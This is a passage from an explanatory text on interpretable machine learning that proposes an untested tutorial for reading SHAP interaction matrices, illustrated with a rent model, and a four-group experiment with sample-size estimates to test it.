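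The chatbot in *Explanation Navigator* reduces part of this risk because ordinary programs calculate the explanations. The language model chooses which program to run and puts the result into words. In a check of 100 questions, the model chose the right program 83 percent of the time. A chatbot could explain interactions in the same way, with a program calculating the predictions for the four combinations of two features and the language model only describing them. Someone would still have to check that its descriptions matched the numbers.

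### A proposed tutorial

Nobody has tested the tutorial proposed here, which is for readers of a SHAP interaction matrix. The table illustrates its four lessons with the rent model.

| Lesson | Likely misreading | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Reference point | The interaction between location and balcony is always 25. | For a central flat with a balcony, it is 25 compared with the average flat, but 100 compared with a plain flat outside the centre. |
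| Units | The 12.5 in the matrix is the whole interaction. | Each of the two cells contains half, so the interaction is 25, in the same units as the rent. |
| What was subtracted | An interaction of −25 means that a balcony lowers the rent outside the centre. | The −25 is what remains after subtracting the average effects. A balcony still adds 50 there. |
| Sign | A positive interaction means that both features raise the prediction. | It means that the prediction is higher than the separate effects would give. Both features may lower it. |

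The lesson on units also has to cover models that add up log-odds, because readers may otherwise read the values as percentage points. The lesson on sign addresses a mistake made by four of the nine people Xuan and colleagues interviewed, who thought that the sign and size of a feature's contribution showed what would happen if the feature changed. One concluded that features with negative contributions had values that were too low and needed to increase.

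Each row gives a mistake, then its correction. The chatbot follows the same principle, which Xuan and colleagues take from research on misconceptions. People revise a mistaken belief more readily when they read that it is wrong, why it is wrong and what the alternative is.

The tutorial should end with a short test and show people their results, since this is what made Chromik and colleagues' online participants lower their ratings. At least one question should be unanswerable. For example, the test could show readers only the matrix that compares the central flat with the average flat, and ask how much the tenant would save by giving up the balcony. Readers would also need the matrix for the flat without a balcony to work out the true saving, but they may be tempted to answer 75.

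### A proposed test of the tutorial

The following experiment is also only a proposal. It would randomly assign people to one of four groups:

| | Interaction matrix | Plain sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Tutorial | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Unrelated text of equal length | Group 3 | Group 4 |

The unrelated text would keep the time equal, which the comparison between the chatbot and the note did not do. The second group's tutorial would teach the same ideas in sentences, so that neither display has the advantage in instruction that CALM's had. The researchers should recruit both laypeople and people with machine learning experience, and randomise within each group, because almost all the benefit of CALM's curves came from the more expert participants.

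The main questions should ask how a prediction would change if one or two features changed. For a fair comparison, both displays must contain the answer. The matrix should therefore compare each case with a single reference case, and the model should have no interactions among three or more features. For the central flat with a balcony, the matrix would then show a main effect of 50 for the balcony and an interaction of 100 split into two halves of 50. A reader could add these three numbers to find that removing the balcony would lower the prediction by 150.

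Other questions should be unanswerable, and researchers should score them separately so that people cannot hide poor reading by always choosing "cannot tell". Some questions should use models without interactions, to identify people who have learned to see interactions where there are none. All the questions should use models that do not appear in the tutorial, and people should take a second test a week later.

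If individual scores have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the experiment would need about 100 people in each group, or 400 in total, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point benefit from the tutorial for each display. It would need about twice as many to detect a 10-point difference between the tutorial's benefits for the matrix and for the sentences, because that comparison is an interaction.

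Comparing groups 1 and 4 may be most useful to a designer. If people who read plain sentences without any teaching do as well as people who have studied the matrix, the designer can use the sentences and skip the tutorial.
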